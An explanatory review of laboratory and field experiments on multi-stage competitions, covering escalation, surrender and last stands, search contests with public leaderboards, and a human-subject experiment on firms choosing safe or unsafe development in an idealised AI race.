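Players who invest less than predicted in the first battle and more than predicted in later ones can spend more or less in total than predicted, depending mostly on how long the contest lasts. In the example with a margin of two, the equilibrium has the pair spending 80 in the first battle and nothing afterwards. Suppose instead that each player invests 30 in the first battle and 10 in every later one. If the contest ends after two battles, the pair has spent 80, as predicted. Every further battle adds 20. If each battle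 is a coin toss, the contest lasts four battles on average. After four battles, the pair has spent 120 on a prize of 100, and the winner has waited longer for it.

The closest comparison, the all-pay best-of-three contests, suggests more waste. Total spending in those contests exceeded the prediction even though they could last no more than three rounds, and a tug-of-war has no such limit. But drawn-out contests do not always lead to overspending. Hörisch and Kirchkamp also studied wars of attrition, in which both sides keep paying until one gives up, and found that participants systematically spent less than predicted.

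Konrad and Kovenock suggest that animal hierarchies and multi-stage decisions in organisations may have developed partly because they reduce fighting. In their model, when players are unequal, the weaker one gives up because even winning a battle would gain them nothing, whereas in a single all-pay auction both would fight. If weaker players keep fighting anyway, adding stages gives them more occasions to do so.

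Players can put less effort into each battle and still waste as much or more overall, even if they make no mistakes. In Karagözoğlu and colleagues' lottery version, a pair competing for a prize of 100 spends 25 in total with a margin of one, 42 with a margin of two and 51 with a margin of three, and the total then levels off at about 55. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves more generally that the players in its model never waste the whole prize, however wide the margin.

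That limit exists because the laggard gives up once the gap is large enough, leaving the leader with easy wins. If the laggard kept investing, even small amounts would add up. For example, if two players each put 5 into every battle whatever the score, it takes 16 battles on average for one to lead by four, and together they spend 160 on a prize of 100.

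## When losing carries a penalty: surrender, last stand or escalation

In the contests described so far, losers lost only the prize and the money they had invested. Outside the laboratory, a firm that loses a race may also go bankrupt, and an army that loses a war may lose its country. Gelder (2014), in *From Custer to Thermopylae*, added a penalty for the loser to a race of all-pay auctions and found that a laggard who should otherwise surrender should instead make a last stand, a burst of investment to avoid losing at once. The leader should defend the lead if the laggard threatens it.

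### What the laggard has to defend

Suppose that the first player to win three battles receives 100 and the loser pays 100. After every battle that leaves the contest undecided, there is a 20 per cent chance that it ends early, with no prize and no penalty. (Gelder's players are impatient instead, which affects their choices in the same way.)

At 2–2, each player gains 100 by winning and loses 100 by losing, so each has 200 at stake and invests 100 on average. Because the prize and the penalty cancel out on average, each player's expected loss is the 100 invested, so reaching the deciding battle is no better than losing outright.

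At 2–1, the laggard pays 100 if the leader wins the next battle. If the laggard wins it, they have an 80 per cent chance of having to play the deciding battle, for an expected loss of 80. The laggard therefore has 20 at stake, entirely because the contest might end before anyone has to pay. If it could not end early, or if there were no penalty, the laggard would have nothing at stake and should give up.

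The leader has much more at stake at 2–1, because winning brings 100 and losing brings an expected loss of 80, a difference of 180. In an all-pay auction between unequal players, neither invests more than the smaller stake, which here is the laggard's 20. The leader picks an amount at random between 0 and 20. The laggard does the same 11 per cent of the time (20/180) and otherwise invests nothing, so the laggard wins the battle about 6 per cent of the time.

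The laggard fights harder at 2–0. Losing still costs 100 and winning still postpones the danger, so the laggard again has 20 at stake. The leader has less reason to fight, because losing this battle would still leave a 2–1 lead. That lead is worth 80, since the leader could then secure the prize by investing 20, or 64 after allowing for the chance that the contest ends early. The leader therefore has only 36 at stake, and the laggard invests something 56 per cent of the time and wins 28 per cent of the time. The laggard makes its last stand at 2–0 rather than 2–1 because the leader's determination to keep a one-battle lead deters it.

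The leader invests 10 on average at either score. Without the penalty, keeping the lead would cost nothing.

The next table shows how the size of the penalty changes the battle at 2–0.

| Penalty for the loser | Laggard's stake | Leader's stake | Laggard's chance of winning the battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| 10 | 2 | 21.6 | 5% |
| 100 | 20 | 36 | 28% |
| 500 | 100 | 100 | 50% |

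This agrees with Gelder's general result that landslides are common when the prize is large relative to the penalty, and close races are common when the penalty is relatively large. With a penalty above 500, the laggard in this example has more at stake than the leader. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* credits Gelder with showing that a player who falls behind may "drastically outperform the frontrunner" if the penalty is severe.

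### Sorting participants into types

Gelder and Kovenock (2017), in *Dynamic behavior and player types in majoritarian multi-battle contests*, tested the predictions that laggards make last stands when losing carries a penalty and surrender when it does not. Pairs of participants competed in 20 all-pay contests, some with a losing penalty and some without, and the first to win four battles took the prize.

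Averages over all participants gave mixed support to these predictions. The evidence was clearer when Gelder and Kovenock looked at how each player's investment changed from battle to battle. Most players fitted one of a few types, such as surrendering, making a last stand or escalating, which meant investing more as the contest went on. The frequency of surrenders and last stands varied with the importance of the penalty, as the theory implies, but escalation was the most prominent pattern.

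A made-up example shows how averages can blur such a result. Three players each lose the first three battles of a contest with a penalty and invest these amounts:

| | Battle 1 | Battle 2 | Battle 3 | Battle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrenders | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes a last stand | 20 | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| Escalates | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Average | 17 | 8 | 12 | 27 |

If the second player also surrenders once the penalty is removed, the average in battle 4 falls from 27 to 13. Anyone who saw only the averages would conclude that laggards keep fighting without a penalty, contrary to the theory, even though two of the three behaved exactly as predicted.

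In battle 4 of the example, the player making a last stand and the player who escalates both invest 40. They differ only in their earlier choices and in how they respond when the penalty disappears, so telling them apart requires looking at the whole sequence.

Chance could produce some apparent escalation, because players in an all-pay auction should randomise. But four amounts drawn independently from the same range would be in rising order only one time in 24. A looser definition of escalation would include more chance cases, though probably not enough to make escalation the most common pattern.

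### Why people escalate

Some escalation is rational. In the example with a penalty of 100, level players should invest 51 on average at 0–0, 72 at 1–1 and 100 at 2–2, because the contest becomes less likely to end early and spare them the penalty as it nears its finish. This applies only while the players keep drawing level, since average investment should drop to 8 for the leader and 1 for the laggard as soon as one leads 1–0. It therefore doesn't explain why a player would raise their investment in every battle, whatever the score.

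Reluctance to waste money already spent is one possible explanation, and Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025) offer some evidence for it in *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*. They had 180 students in Abu Dhabi bid in two stages for a prize of 20 dirhams, which went to the player with the higher total. In one treatment, players saw each other's exact bids after the first stage. A laggard who is 5 dirhams behind should then give up a quarter of the time, regardless of how much they have spent. Goel and colleagues estimate that laggards with that gap gave up about 36 per cent of the time if they had bid nothing in the first stage and about 19 per cent if they had bid 5. Laggards also bid about half a dirham more in the second stage for each extra dirham they had already spent.

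People who habitually bid more could also produce these patterns, so Mago and Sheremeta's contest with a free first round remains the better test of sunk costs.

As in the tug-of-war, average investment may also rise because people who invest little drop out. Konrad and Morath (2019) isolate this effect in an experiment reported in *Escalation in conflict games*.

### When the less determined leave

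Konrad and Morath recruited 422 participants in Munich, mostly students, for a contest with up to five battles. Each battle was a lottery contest for a 450-point prize, which had only a one-in-three chance of being awarded. If nobody received the prize, the players moved on to the next battle against new opponents. If nobody received it in the fifth battle, the contest ended without a winner.

This removes most of the usual reasons to change one's investment between battles. Nobody is ahead or behind, each battle is against a new rival, and the chance of another battle doesn't depend on what anyone invests. The expected prize in each battle is 150, so players who care only about money should invest a quarter of that, 37.5, every time.

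Nobody could leave in the basic version, but in the other, participants chose after the first battle whether to continue or take 60 points and leave. If two opponents disagreed, a coin toss decided for both. In equilibrium, continuing is worth about 90 points, so nobody should leave.

Participants chose to leave about half of the time, which may have been reasonable. If both players invest 50 in every battle, continuing is worth only about 60 points, the same as leaving, so participants who expected their opponents to invest heavily had good reason to leave. Participants were also more likely to leave when their first opponent invested more than they had expected. They would probably not face that opponent next, so the surprise mattered as evidence of how much other participants would invest.

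Konrad and Morath classed participants as strong if they had invested more than average in their first five contests, and as weak if they had invested less. In the next ten contests, strong participants were 15 to 24 percentage points less likely to choose to leave. Average investment rose by 23 per cent after the first battle in the version with an exit, but by less than one point per battle in the basic version, where the same people remained throughout.

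Comparing the two versions separates selection from changes in individual behaviour. If people escalated merely because they had already fought one battle, investment should have risen as much in the basic version. The coin toss kept some participants in the contest against their wishes, so the effect might have been larger if everyone who wanted to leave had been able to.

But selection can raise average investment in two ways. The people who remain are those who invest more, and each of them may also raise their investment because they expect determined opponents. In a lottery contest, a strong player has most reason to invest when the opponent is strong too. Among participants who continued after the exit, weak types invested about 5 points more than in the first battle. This increase may be partly a response to tougher opponents and partly the result of further selection, since the weak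 types who stayed were probably more determined.

In the basic version, weak types did escalate individually, raising their investment by about 1.5 points per battle, while strong types barely changed theirs. Konrad and Morath explain this by learning. Participants stated how much they expected their opponent to invest, and those who invested heavily expected others to do the same. About 60 per cent of participants were weak types, so many players discovered that their opponents were less aggressive than they had feared. A weak player who learns this has more reason to invest, because a modest investment now gives a reasonable chance of winning.

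The learning explanation also predicts that strong types will reduce their investment. They did so in the earlier contests, but the evidence is borderline. Konrad and Morath do not rule out a general tendency to escalate. They calculate, for example, that players who misjudge probabilities in a way other researchers have proposed would invest about 18 points in the first battle and 25 in the fifth.

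Selection probably explains little of the escalation that Gelder and Kovenock found, because they classified people by the sequence of their own choices. A contest to four wins lasts at least four battles, so even a player who loses all of them makes four recorded decisions. Selection is a bigger problem for averages from late battles. A seventh battle takes place only if both players have won three, and few of those players will have given up, because players who fall behind and surrender lose quickly.

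### Quitting against two rivals or five

In a two-player contest, a player who falls behind has only the leader to beat. In *Group Size Effect in Sequential Multi-battle Contests*, Zou and Cai ran contests with three and six players. The first to win two battles received 1,000 tokens, worth $10, and losing carried no penalty. The 120 participants at Virginia Tech each played 12 all-pay contests and 12 lottery contests, either all with three players or all with six.

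The table shows average investment in tokens, with the equilibrium prediction in parentheses.

| | All-pay, three players | All-pay, six players | Lottery, three players | Lottery, six players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle 1 | 230 (334) | 199 (167) | 228 (140) | 166 (84) |
| Battle 2, leader | 344 (1) | 509 (1) | 300 (154) | 345 (162) |
| Battle 2, others | 254 (0) | 156 (0) | 207 (31) | 131 (15) |
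| Battle 3, players with a win | 383 (500) | 473 (500) | 278 (250) | 295 (250) |
| Battle 3, players without a win | 159 (0) | 114 (0) | 164 (0) | 118 (0) |

Leaders invested more in battle 2 than players had in battle 1, and far more than predicted. The players who had lost battle 1 also invested much more than they should have. In the all-pay contest with three players, the winner of battle 1 took the prize 68 per cent of the time, so each of the others had a chance of about 16 per cent, worth 158 tokens. They invested 254 tokens in battle 2 alone. With six players, they invested 156 tokens for a chance worth about 79. The lottery contests show the same pattern.

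Players who were not in the lead invested less on average in battle 2 when there were six contestants than when there were three. Zou and Cai found that more of these players invested nothing in the larger groups, while the amounts that the rest invested did not differ significantly between group sizes. If those amounts were in fact the same, the averages imply that the share of trailing players who invested anything was almost 40 per cent lower in groups of six.

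In the equilibrium of the lottery contest, every player who loses battle 1 cuts investment by the same amount. In the laboratory, some losers stopped investing while others carried on much as before, and adding rivals made more of them stop. Hardly any of them therefore spent close to the average of 156 tokens. That average understates the spending of those who continued, who are the players a leader has to beat.

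Some participants invested nothing in the first battle but joined in later, more often in groups of six. Waiting saves money while the others fight, but risks letting one of them win twice in a row. In the all-pay contests, 31 per cent of players in groups of six never invested at all, compared with 10 per cent in groups of three.

Among players without a win, spending exceeded the prediction by a further 16 to 20 tokens for every 100 tokens they had already spent. Players with a win showed no such link. If habitual heavy spending were the only cause, the link should have appeared in both groups, so this is somewhat better evidence for a sunk-cost effect than the usual correlation. It is still a correlation, and it could also arise because some players stubbornly refuse to give up, whatever they have spent.

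Quitting also depends on loss aversion. Zou and Cai offered participants a series of gambles and classed them as loss-averse if they turned down gambles with at least as much to gain as to lose. In battle 2, loss-averse players without a win invested 130 tokens less than others in the all-pay contests and 66 less in the lotteries. Konrad and Morath found that loss-averse participants were more likely to take the exit payment. In both experiments, players could avoid further losses by giving up. When losing carries a penalty, a player who gives up is sure to pay it, so the people who quit first in an ordinary contest might be the ones who make a last stand.

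## Search contests with a public leaderboard: when leaders stop

In the contests described so far, players get ahead by completing steps or winning battles, and they usually need more steps or wins to finish. In a search contest, players pay for draws, each of which produces an innovation of random quality. A player's score is their best draw so far, and the player with the highest score when the contest ends wins the prize. A design competition works roughly like this, since a firm may build several prototypes but submits only the best.

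The highest score at the deadline wins the prize, so there is no fixed target. If nobody draws again, the leader wins, so another draw helps the leader only if it protects the lead.

Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022), in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, compared two versions of this contest. In one, a public leaderboard showed everyone the highest score so far. In the other, players had private feedback and saw only their own scores.

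### Why the laggard should search more

Suppose two players are in the last round of a leaderboard contest. The prize is $10, and each player can make one more draw for $1. Let p be the chance that a draw beats the leading score.

If the leader does not draw, a laggard who draws wins with probability p. The draw is worth 10p dollars to the laggard, who should pay for it if p is above 10 per cent.

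The leader's draw changes the result only if three things happen. The laggard's draw has to beat the leading score (probability p), the leader's new draw has to beat it too (p again), and the leader's new draw has to be the better of the two (one half). The draw is therefore worth

10 · p · p · ½ = 5p²

dollars to the leader, which exceeds the $1 cost only if p is above 45 per cent.

In the experiment, the average draw was 8 and high draws were rare. With those odds, the leader should stop once the leading score passes 6.4, and the laggard should stop once the leading score passes 18.4.

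| Leading score | Chance that a draw beats it | Worth of a draw to the laggard | Worth of a draw to the leader | Who should draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61% | $4.23 | $1.84 | Both |
| 8 | 37% | $3.68 | $0.68 | Laggard only |
| 16 | 14% | $1.35 | $0.09 | Laggard only |
| 20 | 8% | $0.82 | $0 | Neither |

Both players should search less as the leading score rises, but the leader's incentive disappears much faster because it depends on p squared.

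In earlier rounds, each player must also consider what the other will do next. The leader has more reason to draw, because a higher score protects against several later attempts and may persuade the laggard to give up. The laggard has a reason to wait, because taking the lead early gives the rival time to take it back. If a draw has a 30 per cent chance of beating the leading score, drawing adds $2.00 to the laggard's expected earnings in the last round, but only $1.00 one round earlier and $0.40 two rounds earlier.

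Hudja and colleagues calculate that over a ten-round contest, leaders should draw about 9 per cent of the time and laggards about 39 per cent.

### Searching without a leaderboard

With private feedback, players do not know who is ahead. The economist Curtis Taylor showed in 1995 that each should keep drawing until their score passes a threshold, which is 12.2 with these numbers. At that score, a new draw has a 22 per cent chance of improving on it. The rival will pass 12.2 within ten rounds 92 per cent of the time, and an improved score would then beat the rival's half the time. Multiplying these gives a 10 per cent chance that the draw wins the prize, and that chance is worth exactly the $1 the draw costs.

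In theory, the pair makes an average of 8.4 draws with private feedback and 6.3 with a leaderboard. Without a leaderboard, a player who is winning may keep searching because they don't know they are ahead. A leaderboard can also prompt extra draws, for instance when a player with a score of 13 learns that the rival has 15. The first effect is larger in a ten-round contest, but Hudja and colleagues note that the prediction reverses in very long contests. Their explanation is that a deadline makes it hard for a trailing player to overtake the leader.

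The deadline also leaves the players some profit. Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026), in *Search Contests*, solve the version with no leaderboard and no limit on draws. Each player stops at a score that a new draw would beat with probability

number of players × cost per draw / prize

which is 20 per cent here. The players then spend $10 between them on average, the whole value of the prize, however the quality of draws varies.

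### What two players did

Hudja and colleagues recruited 96 students at Purdue University. Each student played eight ten-round contests with private feedback and eight with a leaderboard. Half of the sessions started with private feedback and half with the leaderboard. Players received $10 at the start of each contest and kept whatever they did not spend. In the leaderboard contests, the screen showed p, the chance that the next draw would beat the leading score, so players did not have to work it out.

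Pairs made 8.50 draws with private feedback, almost exactly as predicted. With a leaderboard they made 7.54, which is 19 per cent more than the predicted 6.34. The leaderboard reduced search by 11 per cent instead of the predicted 24 per cent.

The public leaderboard also lowered the quality of the winning innovation. An earlier version of the paper, *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Innovation Contests* (2019), reports an average winning score of 22.9 with private feedback and 21.5 with a leaderboard, a significant difference. The predicted scores were 23.4 and 21.8.

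The next table shows how often participants drew in the leaderboard contests, with the equilibrium prediction in parentheses.

| | Round 2 | Round 6 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, leading score up to 15 | 61% (59%) | 21% (4%) | 20% (0%) |
| Leader, leading score above 15 | 15% (0%) | 4% (0%) | 6% (0%) |
| Laggard, leading score up to 15 | 70% (59%) | 48% (55%) | 63% (100%) |
| Laggard, leading score above 15 | 56% (8%) | 37% (26%) | 39% (21%) |

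Leaders drew less often than laggards in every case, and both drew less when the leading score was high. Leaders slowed down because they could see they were ahead, not just because they had a good score. In round 6, leaders with a score of 15 or less drew 42 per cent of the time with private feedback, but 21 per cent with a leaderboard.

These leaders drew at least as often as the equilibrium predicted in all six cases, so they were not complacent by that standard. The laggards' persistence did not justify the leaders' extra draws at high scores. In the last round, a draw by a leader with a score above 15 was worth at most 12 cents, even if the laggard was certain to draw.

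Laggards drew too often when the leading score was high and, in the last round, too rarely when it was low. The largest error was in round 2, where they drew 56 per cent of the time against a high score instead of 8 per cent. Many of those scores were too high to beat, and against some of the others laggards would have done better to wait. The extra draws in the leaderboard contests therefore achieved little, which may be why the winning score was no higher than predicted.

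### Four players searched too little

Hudja and colleagues repeated the experiment with 172 new students in groups of four and raised the prize to $30. A leaderboard again reduced search, from 18.8 draws per contest to 14.9, and leaders again drew less often than laggards. But the predictions were 26.2 draws without a leaderboard and 21.4 with one, so participants now searched almost 30 per cent less than predicted.

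Leaders in these groups drew less often than predicted. In round 6, with a leading score of 15 or less, they were predicted to draw every time but did so only 42 per cent of the time. Laggards in the same position were also predicted to draw every time and did so only 51 per cent of the time, so the shortfall was not specific to leaders.

Risk may have discouraged participants from drawing. With private feedback, predicted spending was about $6.50 per player for a one-in-four chance of winning $30. This is profitable on average, but the player loses the $6.50 three times out of four. Participants who preferred sure amounts to gambles in a separate task drew less often in both the two-player and four-player contests.

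But risk aversion should also reduce search in two-player contests, where participants searched at least as much as predicted. Another possible explanation is that participants responded only weakly to the change in the number of players. In two-player leaderboard contests, they used 38 per cent of their opportunities to draw, compared with a predicted 32 per cent. In four-player contests, they used 37 per cent, compared with a predicted 54 per cent. Random mistakes would have a similar effect, because they add draws where the prediction is close to zero, as on Aghion and colleagues' ladder, and remove draws where it is close to the maximum.

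The experiment changed the prize along with the number of rivals, so it can't isolate the effect of adding rivals. In theory, that effect can go either way. Ozdenoren and Erkurt correct Taylor's claim that more rivals always lower the score at which players without a leaderboard stop. If draws are cheap and limited in number, an extra rival can make everyone hold out for a higher score.

Sunk costs seem to have mattered only in the four-player contests. In a separate task, participants paid $5 to start a project worth $7.50 and then chose how much more they would pay to finish it. Those willing to pay more than $7.50 also drew more often when they were behind in the four-player contests, but not in the two-player ones. Using a separate task avoids one weakness of the correlations between early and late spending in other experiments, but the people being compared may still differ in other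 ways.

### Leaderboards on Kaggle

Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, reached the opposite conclusion about leaderboards. They studied 57 contests on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset, with an average of 894 teams per contest. All of the contests had a leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall estimated a model of the teams' decisions and used it to simulate the same contests without one. They found that a leaderboard raised the number of submissions by 21 per cent and the best score by 1.7 per cent.

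An experiment also supports the model's result. Lemus and Marshall ran 44 student contests on Kaggle and included a leaderboard in a randomly chosen half. The contests with a leaderboard had more submissions and better winning scores.

One likely reason for the difference is that Kaggle teams learn more from a leaderboard. In the Purdue experiment, all players had the same odds of a good draw and knew those odds. Kaggle teams differ in ability, and without a leaderboard they have to guess how good a winning entry must be. In the simulations, leaderboards increased submissions most when entries were expensive relative to the prize, because teams without one then tended to stop too early. Kaggle contests also last much longer than ten rounds, 82 days on average. In Goel and colleagues' two-stage contests, total bids were about the same whether players saw their rival's exact first bid, only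 who was ahead, or only whether that bid had reached a certain amount.

Some Kaggle teams became discouraged. The further a team's latest entry fell short of the best score, the more likely that entry was to be the team's last. When an entry raised the best score sharply, most teams submitted about 4 per cent fewer entries afterwards, while teams that finished in the top ten submitted about 5 per cent more. The 5 per cent figure may overstate how much strong teams respond to a threat, because submitting more entries also helps a team finish in the top ten.

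### When slowing down is a mistake

A leader with a score of 8 in the last round of the two-player contest should stop, because another draw would cost $1 and return 68 cents. The leader doesn't have to do anything more to keep the lead, and whoever leads when time runs out wins. In Mago and colleagues' best-of-three lottery contest, the leader still has to win another round and should cut investment only slightly, to 14.1 francs. A leader who cut it to 7 would earn about 4 francs less on average against a trailing player who followed the equilibrium strategy. In Vickers's three-step race, a firm that was tied with two steps left and then takes the lead with one step left should work slightly harder.

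Leaders do not always slow down when they should, as Kassab and Xie's patent race showed. The same happened in contests run by Goel and colleagues. The higher total bid won, so a leader could win with a smaller second bid than the laggard's. After first bids of 5 and 0 dirhams, the leader should bid 5.6 on average in the second stage and the laggard 9.4. Goel and colleagues' estimates imply that leaders actually bid about 9.0 and laggards about 8.8.

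Ludwig and Lünser (2012), in *Observing your competitor*, found that leaders in two-stage tournaments tended to reduce their effort after the first stage and laggards to increase theirs, but the leaders still exerted more. Whether the leaders seem complacent or determined therefore depends on whether they are compared with their own earlier effort or with their rivals. Neither comparison shows whether they made a mistake, because that depends on what more effort would have gained them, given how the contest picks its winner and what the laggards are likely to do.

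Whether a leader stops also depends on the prize. Ozdenoren and Erkurt point out that when AI laboratories tune their models or drug companies screen compounds, a firm's earnings depend on the quality of what it finds, and more than one firm can profit. A leader whose earnings depend on quality has a reason to continue even without a rival. If the winner in the Purdue contest had also received 50 cents for each point of quality, a leader with a score of 8 and no rival left could have expected another draw to bring in $1.47, more than the $1 it cost.

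## An AI race experiment: choosing between safe and unsafe development

Players in the contests so far got ahead by spending money, but in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), they get ahead by taking risks. Two participants play companies racing for "technological supremacy". In each round, each chooses Safe or Unsafe development before seeing the other's choice. Safe development moves a company 1 step and Unsafe moves it 1.5 steps. But the more often a player chooses Unsafe, the more likely that player is to lose everything after winning.

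### The rules

Players earn a small amount each round: 1 unit each if both choose Safe and 2 each if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Unsafe therefore pays 1.4 more than Safe whatever the rival does. The numbers come from a theoretical model in Han, Pereira and colleagues' *To regulate or not* (2019), in which two companies share a market worth 4 in proportion to their speed, and safety work costs 1.

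The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and every later one, it has a 20 per cent chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average. There is no finish line. Whoever has more steps when the race ends wins 100 units, and tied players get 50 each.

The computer then decides whether the winner suffers a setback, which wipes out the round payoffs as well as the prize. The chance of a setback is

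maximum risk × Unsafe choices / rounds played

where the maximum risk is 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment. Tied players face the same kind of draw, each with their own risk. A loser can't suffer a setback and keeps the round payoffs.

In the earlier races, a laggard could save money by giving up. Under these rules, a laggard with no hope of catching up should choose Unsafe every round, because it pays more and carries no risk for a loser. The usual discouragement effect therefore cannot appear, and a laggard who speeds up may be doing so only for the extra 1.4 units (about 3 pence) a round.

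### Nine rounds at three levels of risk

Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and one player always chooses Safe while the other always chooses Unsafe. The Unsafe player wins by 13.5 steps to 9 and has 121.6 units from the prize and nine payments of 2.4. The setback risk is then at its maximum, so the Unsafe player's expected earnings are 109.4 units if the maximum is 10 per cent, 48.6 if it is 60 per cent and 12.2 if it is 90 per cent. The Safe player earns 5.4 units in all three cases.

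The table shows expected earnings for this and other combinations.

| Own choices | Rival's choices | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Unsafe once, otherwise Safe | Always Safe | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |

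If players could only choose Safe throughout or Unsafe throughout, Unsafe would be the better choice at 10 per cent. At 60 and 90 per cent, each player would do best by matching the rival's choice.

In the last row, however, half a step is enough to win, so a single Unsafe choice against a rival who always chooses Safe secures the whole prize. The setback risk is then only a ninth of the maximum, or 10 per cent in the treatment with a 90 per cent maximum. A player who always chooses Safe is therefore easy to exploit at every level of risk. These figures come from a separate calculation based on the rules, not from the experiment, although Fernández Domingos and Han make the same point in words.

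### Four strategies and what they leave out

Fernández Domingos and Han interpret their data using a model with four strategies. One always chooses Safe and another always chooses Unsafe. The other two copy the rival's last choice, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe.

When players can choose only among these four strategies, always Safe is never an equilibrium, because the copier that starts with Unsafe beats it by half a step. When the risk of a setback is 10 or 60 per cent, the equilibrium is for both players to choose Unsafe throughout. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both to use the copier that starts with Safe. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, this copier stays half a step behind for the whole race and earns 16.6 units over nine rounds without any risk. Matching the rival from the start would earn only 6.8, because the players would tie and share the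 prize, and a setback would be likely.

The model leaves out timing. Nobody can win before the fifth round, so a player might wait until then to choose Unsafe. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 per cent and the rival is the copier that starts with Safe. Playing the same strategy as the rival keeps both players on Safe and earns 59 units on average. A player who chooses Unsafe only in round 5 earns slightly more, about 61 units averaged over all possible lengths of the race. If the race ends in that round, this player wins alone and can expect 87 units instead of 55. If it continues, the rival copies the Unsafe choice and catches up, and both face a small risk of a setback. Repeating the Unsafe choice every second round earns about 67 units.

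This calculation, again from the rules, means that the strategy the model selects at 90 per cent is no longer an equilibrium once players can choose their timing. It doesn't identify the equilibrium of the full game, and Fernández Domingos and Han do not derive one. Without that benchmark, nobody can say whether participants chose Unsafe too often, whereas most of the earlier experiments had a benchmark for judging overinvestment.

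The model also has no strategy that depends on the gap between the players, since both copying strategies depend only on the rival's last choice. Fernández Domingos and Han treat them as a rough stand-in for players who speed up when they fall behind. This is reasonable when the gap is half a step, because copying one Unsafe choice can close it. But a model in which choices don't depend on position can't show that position drives behaviour.

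### The preregistered tests

The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid online studies. They received £2 plus their earnings, at £2 per 100 units. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. Participants had to pass a comprehension test, but each pair then played only one race, so they had no chance to learn from a setback or defeat. In most of the earlier experiments, participants played ten or more contests.

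Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their hypotheses and planned tests before collecting data. They expected participants to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected participants' risk attitudes to affect how often they chose Unsafe, but did not predict the direction. The data supported neither hypothesis.

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 55.8 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 per cent and 56.4 per cent of the time when it was 90 per cent. The sample was large enough to make a big difference unlikely, but the higher risk could still have reduced Unsafe choices by perhaps six percentage points. The lack of response is striking because the higher risk cuts expected earnings by three quarters for two players who always choose Unsafe.

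After seeing these results, Fernández Domingos and Han added the treatment with a maximum risk of 10 per cent. Its participants chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time, significantly more than in the other two treatments. One caption in the paper reverses this difference, but the averages are clear. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the three treatments ran at different times and drew different people. South Africans made up 69 per cent of participants at 10 per cent risk, 23 per cent at 60 per cent and 43 per cent at 90 per cent. The differences between treatments were no longer significant once the analysis controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. The change in who took part could also have hidden a real difference between the 60 and 90 per cent treatments.

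To measure their attitudes to risk, participants chose one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. This choice barely predicted how they behaved in the race. Using the same data, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, found a correlation of −0.015 between a participant's gamble and their share of Unsafe choices.

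That may reflect the design of the race more than the people in it. In Hudja and colleagues' search contests, participants could avoid risk by not drawing, and cautious participants drew less often. In this race, a player who chooses Safe risks losing the prize and one who chooses Unsafe risks a setback, so it isn't obvious which a cautious person would choose. One choice among six gambles is also a crude measure of caution.

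### Copying the rival's last choice

All the other findings come from exploratory analyses, which Fernández Domingos and Han designed after the planned tests failed. They used logistic regressions, which estimate how much each factor raises or lowers the odds of an Unsafe choice. The data cover 2,888 choices by 338 participants from the second round onwards.

The clearest result is that participants tended to repeat their rival's last choice. In the simpler regressions, an Unsafe choice by the rival multiplied the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe in the next round by about 2.3, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. The effect was significant in all four regressions that included the rival's last choice.

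Pham and colleagues refitted the fullest regression and got almost identical coefficients. They also trained a different kind of statistical model to predict participants' choices from five facts about the race. The rival's last choice accounted for 48 per cent of the weight in its predictions, compared with 14 per cent for the gap. But the predictions were poor, scoring 54 per cent on a measure where guessing scores 50.

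The result is less secure in the regression that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered to test attitudes to risk. This regression allows some pairs to be more inclined to Unsafe than others, and its coefficient for the rival's last choice is less than half as large and just misses significance (p = 0.057). That coefficient applies only when the participant had just chosen Safe, so it probably understates the average response. Some of the original association may also reflect the pair's whole history instead of the last round. Players who have provoked each other several times will both choose Unsafe often, and the regression treats this as a feature of the pair. The computer matched players at random, so much of the similarity within pairs probably developed during the race.

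It is less clear why participants copied their rivals. They may have wanted to punish the rival, or taken the rival's choice as a sign of what a sensible person would do. Or they may have wanted to protect their position, since a player who correctly expects another Unsafe choice can keep the gap constant by matching it. A related experiment by Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, suggests that participants can make such calculations. Two players chose between a safe and a risky option, and the experimenters varied how strongly the outcomes of the risky options were correlated. In theory, this correlation and the size of one player's lead both affect how much risk the players should take, and participants mostly behaved as predicted.

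In the preregistered regression, participants who had just chosen Unsafe were less likely to choose it again, especially if the rival had chosen Safe. This would fit players who take a half-step lead and then go back to Safe, but the main regressions show no clear sign of this pattern.

### Does falling behind make people choose Unsafe?

The paper's title makes this claim, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for copying. In the regressions without interaction terms, the coefficients for being ahead are positive (0.106 and 0.065), so players who were further ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything. Neither coefficient is significant at the 5 per cent level.

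The claim is based on two fuller regressions, in which the effect of the gap can depend on what both players did in the previous round. The table shows the coefficients for each extra step ahead. A negative coefficient means that players further behind chose Unsafe more often, as the title implies.

| Previous round | First-round choice not included | First-round choice included |
|---|---|---|
| Both players chose Safe | −0.238 | −0.296 |
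| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | −0.037 | −0.078 |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | +0.210 | +0.170 |
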